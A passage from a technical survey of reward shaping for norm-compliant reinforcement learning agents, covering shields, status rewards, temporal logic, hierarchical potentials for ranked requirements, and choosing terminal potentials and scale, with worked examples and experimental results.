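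In the third test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The baseline agent failed to keep the cart in range in most trials, and both kinds of advice helped considerably. When the researchers gave the range as 2 units instead of 2.4, the shield restricted the cart too much, and the agent earned less reward with the shield than with the potential.

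They also used a 6-by-6 grid in which the advice was to move only down or right. The advice was correct until they added a wall, which blocked the way down from the cells above it. The calculated potential performed about as well as one designed by hand, and both beat the baseline with and without the wall. The shield performed best without the wall but fell short of the maximum reward with the wall.

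In these small tasks, a shield consistently did at least as well as a potential when the advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong. The researchers measured reward, not how often the agents violated the formula.

### When the formula is a binding norm

Jiang and colleagues count it as a success that their agent learns to violate the formula when doing so earns more reward. This is right if the formula is advice, because an agent that follows bad advice forever is a poor learner. They do treat it as advice, describing the actions outside the safe set as "not recommended" rather than unsafe.

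If the formula is a binding norm, the results lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the cleaning robot has to stay in the kitchen because people are asleep next to the corridor. The shielded robot then behaves correctly, and it earns less reward because it lets them sleep. The robot with the potential complies for a while, then discovers the dirt in the corridor and starts waking them up.

A penalty can turn the norm into correct advice. For example, suppose the robot earns an average of 0.30 per step by staying in the kitchen, and 0.40 by spending half its time in the corridor. A penalty for each step in the corridor lowers the 0.40 average by half the penalty, so any penalty above 0.20 makes staying in the kitchen better than that policy. If the penalty is large enough to make shorter visits worse too, "always stay in the kitchen" is the best way to earn the penalised reward. The experiments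 with correct advice suggest that the potential would then help the robot learn to comply sooner, but random exploration would still cause violations, as it did for the robot that had to keep a person in view.

There is little direct evidence for this combination. Researchers who work on norms still use automata, but they have mostly attached penalties to them without adding a potential, as Neufeld and colleagues did in Pac-Man.

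### Rewarding a change in a norm's status

A slightly older method needs neither a safe set nor a list of possible transitions. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, trained a simulated robot to buy a pack of batteries in a store with 13 items for sale. The robot had to pick up the batteries, pay at the cash register and leave by the door, in that order. After each step, a program checked the robot's history and classed each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. The designer could then attach a reward to each change of status.

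With fixed rewards for each change, the robot could break one rule about the order of events and still collect rewards for the others, so it might settle for partly correct behaviour. To prevent this, Tomic and colleagues tried either stopping these rewards after any violation or restarting the episode immediately. Restarting worked slightly better.

The status rewards made learning much easier. In a simpler version without the rule about leaving, a robot rewarded only for fulfilling every norm learned to do so in just one of ten trials of four million steps. With status rewards, performance improved steadily even on the harder version, though not every trial came close to the best policy in that time. The robot did best when the researchers also cut its inputs from 162 numbers to 39, mostly by leaving out details of objects not mentioned in the norms.

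However, this robot received no reward for theft. Apart from a tiny penalty per step, all its reward came from following the norms. The experiment therefore shows that status rewards help an agent learn a sequence of required actions, but it did not test whether they can outweigh a gain from breaking the norms.

A designer can turn the same idea into a potential by scoring the statuses instead of the changes, for example −1 for violated, 0 for neutral and 1 for fulfilled. Scoring statuses matters when a norm can lapse and come back into force, because an agent that gets a fixed reward for each fulfilment could go round in circles to collect it, like the bicycle. For the robot that has to ring its bell, this potential adds 0.9 to the reward as soon as the robot rings. But like any potential on states, it cannot favour ringing until the robot has tried it once.

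### What temporal logic expresses badly

Jiang and colleagues write their formulas in linear temporal logic. Neufeld proves in the 2023 dissertation that no formula in this logic can express an obligation. Suppose some formula meant "ringing is obligatory" and was true of exactly the trips that comply. Its negation would mean "ringing is not obligatory". No trip can violate that, so the negation would be true of every trip. Both the formula and its negation would then be true of any trip where the robot rings, which is a contradiction.

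This is only a minor problem for deriving a potential, because the procedure needs only a formula that separates compliant trips from violating ones. For a simple conditional norm O(p | q), that formula is □(q → p). Such a formula is harder to find when norms have exceptions, conflict with one another, refer to actions or specify what to do after a violation.

Linear temporal logic has no way to let one rule override another, so the designer has to write every exception into the rule itself. If the robot may cross the lawn during roadworks, □¬lawn becomes □(lawn → roadworks). In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld gives the more complicated example of a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. To apply this law, a program also needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding and a definition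 of "safe". Exceptions can themselves have exceptions, so Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proposes an algorithm for extracting the reasons that suspend a norm and those that reinstate it.

Neufeld's dissertation automates part of this work. The designer writes the norms in a deontic logic that can handle exceptions, and a program checks every combination of labels for violations. In one example, the norm is to save electricity when a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving it. Of the four combinations, only "lights on, room empty" breaks the norm, so the program returns the formula □¬(on ∧ empty). The number of combinations doubles with each label and passes a million at twenty labels, but the program has to run only once, before training. For norms of this kind, a designer who wants a potential could skip the formula and the automaton,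 because the check already produces the list of bad states from which W is calculated.

Two norms can conflict so that no action satisfies both. Suppose noon is three steps away, the robot is at the start, and the fence round the lawn is gone. The path takes four steps, so the robot can deliver by noon only if it crosses the forbidden grass. If the designer has joined the two norms with "and", neither action is in the safe set. The designer can give the deadline priority by adding an exception to the lawn rule that lets the robot cross when it can't otherwise arrive on time.

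But the robot can exploit that exception. Suppose noon is four steps away, which is just enough time for the path. If the robot waits for one step, the path becomes too slow and the exception allows it onto the lawn. It then arrives after three steps in total, for a return of 8.10 instead of 7.29, without breaking the rule as written. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The potential does not discourage waiting, which is in the safe set because it leads to a state with a permitted action. A designer could prevent norm avoidance by penalising any step onto the lawn, even when the exception applies. Waiting gains 0.81 but delays the penalty by one step, which discounts it by a factor of 0.9, so the penalty has to exceed 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.90. This would also unfairly penalise a robot that was delayed by something outside its control, and Neufeld leaves open how to distinguish it from one that waited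 to exploit the exception.

Norms about actions cause a different problem when the labels describe only states. Neufeld considers a rule that drivers must sound the horn if an oncoming car swerves into their lane. A change from a state with a swerving car to a state without one is not a reliable label for sounding the horn, because the other driver may fail to react to the horn, or may correct course when nobody has sounded it. It is better to label the action itself, as Neufeld and colleagues do in their work on restraining bolts.

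A single formula cannot capture a contrary-to-duty norm, which applies only once another norm has been violated. Suppose a robot must stay off the lawn but, if it is on the lawn, must leave by the nearest edge. Neufeld proves that adding the second rule to a formula for full compliance changes nothing, since a robot that never steps onto the lawn never has to leave it. If the formula instead accepts either staying off the lawn or leaving it properly, the original prohibition has no effect, and the robot may cross any number of times.

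The distance score outside the safe set happens to help with this rule because it rises as the robot gets closer to the edge of the lawn, so it favours the quickest way off. The automaton has to reset once the robot is off the grass, or every later action in the episode will count as unsafe. The distance score would not help with a duty to report the damage to the gardener, because reporting brings the robot no closer to the edge. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, counts violations instead, so that breaking a norm and then neglecting the remedy is worse than breaking the norm alone. With automata, the designer can get the same effect by giving the duty to report its own automaton and penalty, and deriving a second potential from that automaton.

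## Combining several ranked norms in one potential

An agent usually has several norms to follow, and some matter more than others. A designer who has a potential for each norm can add them up, because a sum of potentials is itself a potential. But with a plain sum, following minor norms can make up for breaking a major one. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) proposes a potential that multiplies scores as well as adding them, so that following a minor norm adds nothing while the agent is breaking a major one.

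### Seven requirements in three ranks

Their main example is a car on a walled track, with seven requirements:

| Requirement | Rank |
|---|---|
| Never hit the walls | Safety |
| Complete a lap in a limited time | Target |
| Stay near the centre of the track | Comfort |
| Stay above a minimum speed | Comfort |
| Stay below a maximum speed | Comfort |
| Steer gently | Comfort |
| Send smooth commands to the motor and steering | Comfort |

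These requirements can conflict. For example, a car that always keeps up its speed and never steers sharply will hit the wall at a tight bend. Safety therefore comes first, then the target, then comfort.

Safety requirements resemble maintenance obligations that last the whole episode, and the target resembles an achievement obligation. Comfort requirements are weaker than norms because the formal definition counts them as satisfied whatever the agent does. A designer who has to enforce a legal speed limit should therefore make it a safety requirement. Berducci and colleagues leave legal and ethical objectives for later work.

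Other researchers rank driving rules more finely. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* has five ranks: safety, risk reduction, lane keeping, progress and comfort. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, lets the order depend on the situation, so that an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road. Berducci and colleagues' formula works for any number of ranks, but the designer must fix their order in advance.

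### Scoring three states

Each requirement φ has a score r(φ, s) between 0 and 1 in the current state s. A safety requirement scores 1 if the state satisfies it and 0 if not. For other requirements, the score falls gradually from 1 as the state gets further from satisfying them. For example, the score for the requirement to complete a lap is the fraction of the lap that the car has completed.

The potential, which Berducci and colleagues write as Ψ, multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements and adds up the results:

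Ψ(s) = Σ_φ [ r(φ, s) × product of r(φ′, s) over every φ′ ranked above φ ]

For the car, let S be the safety score, T the lap score and C the sum of the five comfort scores. The formula is then

Ψ = S + S × T + S × T × C

The table compares three cars that are each halfway round the track. The second car steers sharply and sends jerky commands, so it scores 0 on those two requirements. The third is touching the wall, so it loses the comfort score for staying near the centre but keeps the other comfort scores.

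| State | S | T | C | Ψ | Average of the seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and comfortable | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.93 |
| Safe but jerky | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.64 |
| Unsafe but comfortable | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |

A plain average gives the car against the wall the same score as the safe but jerky one. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains with a reward that averages the scores of the traffic rules that apply in the current scene. It also adds a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied, but this bonus would be the same for both cars, since each satisfies four of the seven requirements.

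The formula ranks safety strictly above the target and comfort, because an unsafe car scores 0 and a safe one scores at least 1. But it does not rank the target strictly above comfort. A safe car that has completed 90% of the lap with no comfort scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while a safe, fully comfortable car that has completed 30% scores 1 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 2.8. A strict ranking would score the first car higher, because it has completed more of the lap.

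Scores within a rank are added together, so a gain on one comfort requirement can offset a loss on another. If one requirement is a norm and another is only a preference, the designer should put them in different ranks.

### Results in simulation and on small race cars

Berducci and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: driving alone, following another car, landing a spacecraft near an obstacle, walking on two legs over flat ground, and doing the same over rough ground. The base reward was 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. Breaking a safety requirement ended the episode, so the agent could earn nothing more.

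They trained ten agents for each task and type of reward, using soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. Training lasted one to three million steps, and each agent then ran 50 test episodes. In the table, the first figure is the share of episodes in which the agent stayed safe and reached the target. The figure in brackets is the same share weighted by how often the agent satisfied the comfort requirements.

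| Task | Hierarchical potential | Reward designed by experts | Weighted sum of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 73% (33%) | 74% (20%) | 75% (35%) |
| Following a car | 99% (46%) | 97% (34%) | 81% (37%) |
| Landing | 91% (89%) | 72% (72%) | 91% (91%) |
| Walking, flat ground | 96% (48%) | 99% (51%) | 43% (20%) |
| Walking, rough ground | 85% (44%) | 29% (17%) | 3% (2%) |

The weighted sum used weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. It did as well as the hierarchical potential when the car drove alone and in the landing task, but failed at walking. The hierarchical potential was the only one of the three to do reasonably well on every task. Agents trained with two other rewards, which treated the task as a single temporal-logic formula, succeeded in at most 49% of episodes on any task.

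To see what the comfort requirements contributed, the researchers also trained agents with a potential that left them out. These are the shares of time for which the car driving alone satisfied each requirement:

| Comfort requirement | In the potential | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Gentle steering | 27% | 8% |
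| Smooth commands | 70% | 32% |

The car drove more smoothly and nearly always stayed within the maximum speed, but it spent about half its time below the minimum speed. Berducci and colleagues describe the effect of the comfort requirements as positive in all tasks. That is a fair description of the average, but not of every requirement. When following another car, the agent kept the desired minimum distance 55% of the time with the comfort requirements and 85% without them.

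They also ran simulation-trained policies on real one-tenth-scale race cars. One car drove smoothly round a track and another followed a leading vehicle at a comfortable distance. These demonstrations did not include crash rates or comfort measurements.

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to eight tasks in the journal version, *HPRS*, adding a cart with a pole, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The humanoid stayed safe and reached its target in 74% of episodes, compared with 99% with the experts' reward, but it moved more comfortably when it succeeded. They caution that handling large numbers of conflicting requirements is still an open problem, as they tested at most seven.

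### Why did comfort improve?

Berducci and colleagues prove that their shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agent receives the base reward only for reaching the target, so meeting the comfort requirements should not by itself benefit a fully trained agent. Yet adding these requirements to the potential raised the share of time spent below the maximum speed from 36% to 99%.

The discount factor may be part of the answer. The proof is for undiscounted episodes, so the shaping reward is Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), with no γ. But the 2021 paper lists γ = 0.99 in its experimental settings, and the journal version uses the same value. Berducci and colleagues do not discuss this difference. The following analysis is derived from their formula and is not one of their findings.

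If γ is missing from the shaping reward but the agent still discounts, the delivery robot's optimal policy can change. Suppose the lawn has a potential of −20 and every other state has a potential of 0. With the correct formula, the loss on stepping onto the grass and the later gain cancel, as before. Without γ, the robot loses 20 and gains 20 one step later. Discounting reduces that gain to 18, leaving a net penalty of 2 for crossing the lawn. This lowers the lawn's value from 9.00 to 7.00, below the path's 7.29, so taking the path becomes optimal.

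The same happens over longer runs. The shaping rewards for the first three steps, each with its discount, are:

- first step: Ψ(s₁) − Ψ(s₀)
- second step, times γ: γΨ(s₂) − γΨ(s₁)
- third step, times γ²: γ²Ψ(s₃) − γ²Ψ(s₂)

The agent gains Ψ(s₁) in the first line but loses only γΨ(s₁) in the second, which leaves (1 − γ)Ψ(s₁). The same fraction of every later potential remains, so after T steps the total is

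−Ψ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Ψ(s₁) + γΨ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) Ψ(s_(T−1))] + γ^(T−1) Ψ(s_T)

The first term is the same for every policy. The middle part is a continuing reward for being in high-potential states, and the last term depends on where the episode ends.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reach the same quantity by starting from the correct shaping reward. They split it into the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). Leaving out γ removes the per-step term, which is equivalent to using the correct shaping reward and adding (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the base reward on every step.

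With γ = 0.99, the addition is 1% of the potential per step, but it accumulates. If one policy keeps the potential at 1 over steps 1 to 99 and another keeps it at 0, and both end in the same state, the first earns an extra 1 − 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.63. This is more than the discounted value at the start of a reward of 1 for reaching the target on the hundredth step, which is 0.37.

The size of this effect depends on γ, which designers usually choose for other reasons. Over the same 99 steps, the extra reward would be about 0.09 with γ = 0.999 and almost 1 with γ = 0.9.

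### A speed limit on the track

The continuing reward can be large enough to make a car obey a speed limit. One of the tracks was 21.25 metres long, the car chose an action every tenth of a second, and the maximum comfortable speed was 3.5 metres per second. If the car can travel at up to 4 metres per second, it completes the lap in 54 actions at that speed but scores 0 on the speed requirement. At 3 metres per second, it takes 71 actions and satisfies every requirement. This example assumes full marks for everything else, with lap progress rising steadily from 0 to 1.

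| Shaping reward | Return at 4 m/s | Return at 3 m/s | Better speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.49 | 4 m/s |
| γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), terminal potential 0 | −0.41 | −0.51 | 4 m/s |
| Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), terminal potential 0 | 0.94 | 1.34 | 3 m/s |
| Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), terminal potential as scored | 4.47 | 4.81 | 3 m/s |

Under the base reward, breaking the speed limit gives the car a higher return, because a faster lap brings the reward sooner. Correct shaping lowers both returns by 1, so speeding still has the higher return. If the shaping term omits γ, keeping to the limit has the higher return, whether or not the designer sets the terminal potential to 0. The driving in the experiments was slower and smoother, as one would expect from this calculation.

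The last row is the closest to the published method, whose formula makes no exception for terminal states. Setting the terminal potential to 0 without also restoring γ would be a mistake, because the car could then do better by never finishing the lap. Suppose it is about to finish and has 100 actions left. Crossing the line earns 1. If the car stops just short of the line, it breaks only the minimum speed norm and has a potential of about 6, so waiting earns about 6 × 0.63 = 3.78. With the terminal potential as scored, crossing the line also brings a final potential of 7, which makes finishing better again.

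### Faster learning as an explanation

The comfort requirements could also have improved behaviour without changing the optimal policy. A potential affects what an agent tries first, and these agents had not finished learning. When driving alone, they still failed to complete a safe lap in 27% of episodes. Without discounting, every policy that is certain to finish the lap safely also earns the same return, so the potential could have led agents to a comfortable one.

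Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that correct shaping can make a large difference to agents with limited training. Their agents had to cross a small grid through a gap in a line of lava and could see only the cells around them. They learned faster with a potential based on the shortest open route to the goal than without shaping, but a potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit. Both potentials used γ and were 0 in terminal states, so neither changed the optimal policy and the difference came from learning.

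They also warn against attributing a behaviour to a term just because it appears in a formula. In a related task, some agents got stuck in loops, and the per-step term seemed an obvious cause because it gave them a small reward for standing still. The loops remained when the researchers shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised instead.

Still, faster learning is not a complete explanation. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, notes that earlier reports of faster convergence came mostly from grid worlds and low-dimensional systems. The car steers by 64 distance readings, so those reports are weak evidence about it. Faster learning also does not explain why a car would keep driving slowly once it had learned that a quick lap earns more reward. With discounting, the base reward favours speed, so comfort gained only through early learning should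 fade with further training.

Both effects probably contributed. The continuing reward follows from the published formula and discount factor, but the experiments do not show how much of the improvement it caused. A researcher could test this by training the same agents with and without γ in the shaping reward. If the improvement came only from early learning, agents trained with the correct formula, which includes γ, should show it too, and it should shrink in both groups as training continues. If it came from the continuing reward, it should last only in the agents trained without γ.

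A follow-up paper, Berducci and Grosu's *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), does include γ. It uses the same kind of potential for the target and comfort requirements but does not measure what the comfort requirements contribute, so its results cannot settle the question. It also removes safety from the potential and makes it a constraint. Each violation has a cost, and the algorithm accepts a new policy only if a statistical test indicates, with 95% confidence in the experiments, that the policy's expected cost is acceptable. Constraints suit the highest-ranked norms better, because a potential cannot enforce them when breaking them earns more reward.

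If lower-ranked norms are also meant to affect the optimal policy, the designer should put them in the base reward instead of omitting γ from the shaping term. For the two laps above, speeding is ahead by 0.092. A penalty of just over 0.0022 for each action above the limit would reverse this. The designer can then add the hierarchical potential, with γ and a terminal potential of 0, to help the car learn.

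## Setting the end-of-episode value, sign and scale

The policy-invariance theorem requires every terminal state to have a potential of 0, even if its score under the norm would be different. Designers can choose the sign and size of the other potentials, but a poor choice can cause many violations during training.

### Zero at every true ending

Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, but its actions affect the first term by determining where and when the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removes that term by setting Φ(s_N) to 0.

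Suppose the delivery robot receives a penalty of 2 for stepping onto the lawn, which makes the path optimal. The designer then gives the goal a potential of 5, because it is the best place on the map, and leaves every other state at 0.

| Potential of the goal | Path, four steps | Lawn, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.29** | 7.00 |
| 5 | 7.29 + 0.9⁴ × 5 = 10.57 | 7.00 + 0.9² × 5 = **11.05** |

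Both routes end in the same state, but discounting reduces the 5 points less on the shorter route. Any goal potential above about 1.88 makes the violation optimal, and further training will not correct it.

Without discounting, a designer could safely give all endings the same non-zero potential. Different potentials would still bias the agent towards endings with higher potential. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

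Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step only moves the problem back by one state, as Grześ found after once suggesting it. For example, if the lawn has a potential of −5, the robot loses 4.5 on entering and should gain 5 on leaving for the goal. Without that last gain, the lawn route is worth 4.50 instead of 9.00, so the robot takes the path even if the base reward has no penalty. The designer might think the shaping had worked, when the omission had accidentally added a penalty of 4.5 to the lawn route.

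When a neural network computes the potential, it will usually give terminal states a non-zero score. Bahrpeyma advises programmers to set those scores to 0 explicitly.

### Time limits

Many training episodes end at a time limit. Grześ sets the potential to 0 there, as at every other episode end, whereas Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at a time limit. Either can be right, depending on what the limit means.

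*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) distinguishes time limits that belong to the task from those that only restart training. If the robot's shift ends at noon, nothing after noon counts, and the robot's state should include the time remaining. If a simulator returns the robot to the start every 200 moves to give it varied experience, the robot should learn as though it could carry on. The update must then include the estimated value of the last state, as it would after any other step. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for training environments, signals a true ending as "termination" and a cut-off as "truncation".

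The end-of-episode potential has to match the update. Suppose every path cell has a potential of 4, and the episode stops as the robot moves from Path 2 to Path 3. Path 3 is worth 10 under the base reward, so its learned value with shaping is 10 − 4 = 6.

| Potential used for Path 3 | Estimated value of Path 3 added? | Target for the move | When this is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 5.0 | The limit only restarts training |
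| 0 | No | −4.0 | The task really ends there |
| 0 | Yes | 1.4 | Never |
| 4 | No | −0.4 | Never |

The kind of time limit also affects compliance. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can gain 1 point by jumping into a trap, but it then loses 1 point on every later step. An agent that observes the time remaining learns to wait and jump at the last moment. A robot whose task ends at noon could likewise learn to break a rule just before noon if the penalty would come afterwards.

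They saw something similar with a simulated one-legged robot. When its input included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. When they treated the time limit as a cut-off instead, a robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

### When a violation ends the episode

Some violations, such as a collision that wrecks the robot, end the episode. The terminal potential is 0, so the last shaping reward is γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s). If the potential before the violation is negative, the agent receives a positive shaping reward for committing it.

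Negative potentials are common because designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Suppose the start has a potential of −4 and the three path cells, Path 1 to Path 3, have −3, −2 and −1. A flower bed lies beside Path 1, and driving into it ends the episode with no base reward. From Path 1, driving into the flowers earns a shaping reward of 3, while continuing along the path earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2.

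The optimal policy is still to continue along the path, with a shaped value of 11.10 against 3 for driving into the flowers. But if the robot learns with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and drives into the flowers on its first visit to Path 1, its estimate for that action rises to 1.5 while its estimate for continuing is still 0. After that, it continues only when it explores, about one visit in twenty. It needs four trips along the rest of the path before the estimate for continuing overtakes the one for the flowers. This takes about 80 visits, about 76 of which end in the flower bed. Without shaping, the robot would damage the flowers about three times on average before favouring the path.

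*Reward Machines* (2020) reports the same problem in a task where a robot must deliver coffee in an office without breaking decorations. The method calculates negative potentials from the task description. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and earns a shaping reward of 0.9, or 1.0 if the robot already has the coffee, whereas picking up the coffee earns 0.

A designer cannot fix this by giving only the bad ending a low potential, because all terminal potentials have to be 0. For the same reason, the lawn could not have its earlier potential of −5 if stepping onto it ended the episode.

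Another remedy is a penalty of more than 3 for driving into the flowers, which would outweigh the shaping reward. Alternatively, with look-ahead advice, the designer could give that action a potential of −3 and all others 0. The robot would still receive 3 for the violation, but it would add the −3 back to the action's value when choosing, so it would avoid the flowers from the start except when exploring. The designer can also add a constant to make the potentials positive.

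### An experiment with lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiment also directly tests how negative potentials affect fatal mistakes. Agents had 324 steps to cross a 9-by-9 grid, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. In a second task, a wall with a single gap replaced the lava. The agents had no memory and saw only an area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

Both the straight-line and shortest-route potentials were the negative distance to the goal, scaled from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Another group of agents received a naive bonus equal to any rise in the straight-line potential, with no deduction when it fell.

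The researchers ran each condition with ten random seeds, for 160 runs, and each run trained an agent with PPO for three million steps. They registered their main comparisons in advance. They measured learning speed by the area under the curve of success rate over training, which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and 0 for one that never does. "Early deaths" are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

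| View | Extra reward | Learning speed, lava | Early deaths | Learning speed, wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | None | 0.56 | 22.5% | 0.89 |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% | 0.90 |
| 7 × 7 | Shortest-route potential | 0.84 | 28.9% | 0.88 |
| 7 × 7 | Naive bonus | 0.00 | 7.7% | 0.00 |
| 5 × 5 | None | 0.44 | 18.7% | 0.94 |
| 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 58.2% | 0.82 |
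| 5 × 5 | Shortest-route potential | 0.79 | 43.0% | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-route potential improved learning speed by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one, compared with no shaping. The 0.27 difference is only just significant (p = 0.0499). The shortest-route potential also improved on the straight-line potential, by 0.39 and 0.34 respectively. Agents without shaping mostly failed because they could not find the gap, and the shortest-route potential led them to it. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning on the wall task.

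The straight-line potential also more than doubled early deaths with the larger view and tripled them with the smaller one. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The shortest-route potential has the same fault but caused fewer deaths, probably because it also drew agents towards the gap and away from most of the lava.

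The researchers also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to the lava, as a designer might do to mark the edge of a forbidden area. This did not help. Early deaths were 56.3%, compared with 53.3% without the change, and learning speed hardly changed. The lower potential discourages moving next to the lava, but it also raises the reward for stepping into the lava from there.

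The naive bonus was the only method that failed in all 20 runs. An agent could collect a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two cells, while the task reward for reaching the goal was less than 1. These agents had the fewest early deaths because they looped instead of trying to cross, so anyone comparing the methods by death rate alone would have chosen the naive bonus.

### Loops and the per-step term

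Correct shaping did not prevent loops on the wall task with the smaller view. Three of the ten agents with the shortest-route potential never learned to reach the goal, although all ten agents without shaping did.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′), the part of the shaping reward that does not measure progress. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1, an agent that stands still earns 0.01 per step from this term. That adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 over a successful episode of 20 steps. Discounting and the last shaping reward offset this difference in the return, but the agent learns from individual steps and short stretches of experience. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more total undiscounted reward than those that reached the goal.

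But when the researchers reversed the term by adding 1 to every non-terminal potential, two of ten agents still never learned, so the cause of the loops is unknown. They suggest, but did not test, that the agent's limited view may have made its value estimates poor, or that normalising the rewards may have interfered.

They also found no clear evidence that the size of the view changed the benefit of shaping. All these results come from two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, so the size of the effects may differ on other tasks or with other settings.

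### Adding a constant

Adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential lowers the shaping reward by (1 − γ)c on an ordinary step and by c on the last step. The return of every episode that reaches a true ending falls by exactly c, so the best policy does not change, but the rewards for individual steps can change greatly.

For the robot beside the flower bed, adding 4 gives potentials of 0 at the start and 1, 2 and 3 along the path. Driving into the flowers now earns −1 instead of 3, and continuing along the path earns 0.8 instead of 1.2. A single accident is enough to make the robot prefer the path, but the last step into the goal earns 7 instead of 11, which is a weaker signal of success.

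Müller and Kudenko calculated which constant would help an agent learn fastest. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only when the reward, including shaping, exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, this should happen for steps that raise the potential and not for other steps. If the base reward on an ordinary step is r, adding

b / (γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

to the non-terminal potentials removes the influence of both Q₀ and r on ordinary steps.

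They tested the formula on a grid with γ = 0.95, using starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting estimate. When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant produced mixed results. With starting estimates of 0, it lowered the potentials by 20, which raised the shaping reward for ending an episode anywhere by 20. They also set the potential to 0 when an episode reached its time limit, and some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

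Two further tests show that the best sign depends on how episodes end. In Cart Pole, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends if it fails. Every positive value of b led to scores close to zero, probably because, with γ = 0.99, each unit of b raises the shaping reward for dropping the pole by 100. In Mountain Car, where the only true ending is reaching the top of a hill, b = 1 gave the best policies. Negative potentials are therefore safest when only success ends an episode, and positive potentials are safest when a violation can end it.

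### Choosing the scale

A potential can also be too large. When the only reward is for reaching the goal and the starting estimates are 0, Müller and Kudenko's conditions put the potentials between 0 and the goal reward, which is 10 for the delivery robot. If Path 3 had a potential of 12, moving from there to the customer's door would earn 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot's first success would lower its estimate for that move.

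With a high positive potential, the agent can also lose reward for a small improvement. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the potential rises from 50 to 50.4, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.10. A car that slows down gradually towards the speed limit could lose reward at every step. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by setting the potential to 32 raised to the power of the original score. If the original score runs from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, any improvement of more than about 0.003 earns a positive shaping reward, provided no constant is added to the potential.

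Very large potentials also magnify a neural network's errors. With a potential of −500 on the lawn, the learned value of leaving it is 510. A 1% error in that value is 5.1, about three times the 1.71 difference between the two routes.

In practice, designers have to find a good scale by experiment. In their Atari tests, Adamczyk and colleagues multiplied the agent's value estimates by a constant to get the potential. Performance improved up to a multiplier of about 2 and then declined. Even with the best multiplier for each game, shaping made results worse in six of the 40 games. Their proof of convergence covers multipliers only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for the discount factor they used, so they could not have used it to find the best value.

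### Reward normalisation and clipping

Many training programs rescale rewards to keep them in a manageable range. Dividing all rewards by the same fixed number does not change how the policies rank. But programs usually update the divisor during training, so the shaping rewards may no longer cancel. Suppose the divisor is 2 when the robot enters the lawn and 2.5 when it leaves. The loss of 4.5 becomes 2.25, while the later gain of 5 becomes 2, or 1.8 after discounting, which leaves a net penalty of 0.45. Such a large change within one episode is unlikely, and the effect should fade as the divisor settles.

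A more lasting problem is that large shaping rewards increase the divisor, which shrinks the task reward and any penalties for violations. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately, and normalising them separately if necessary.

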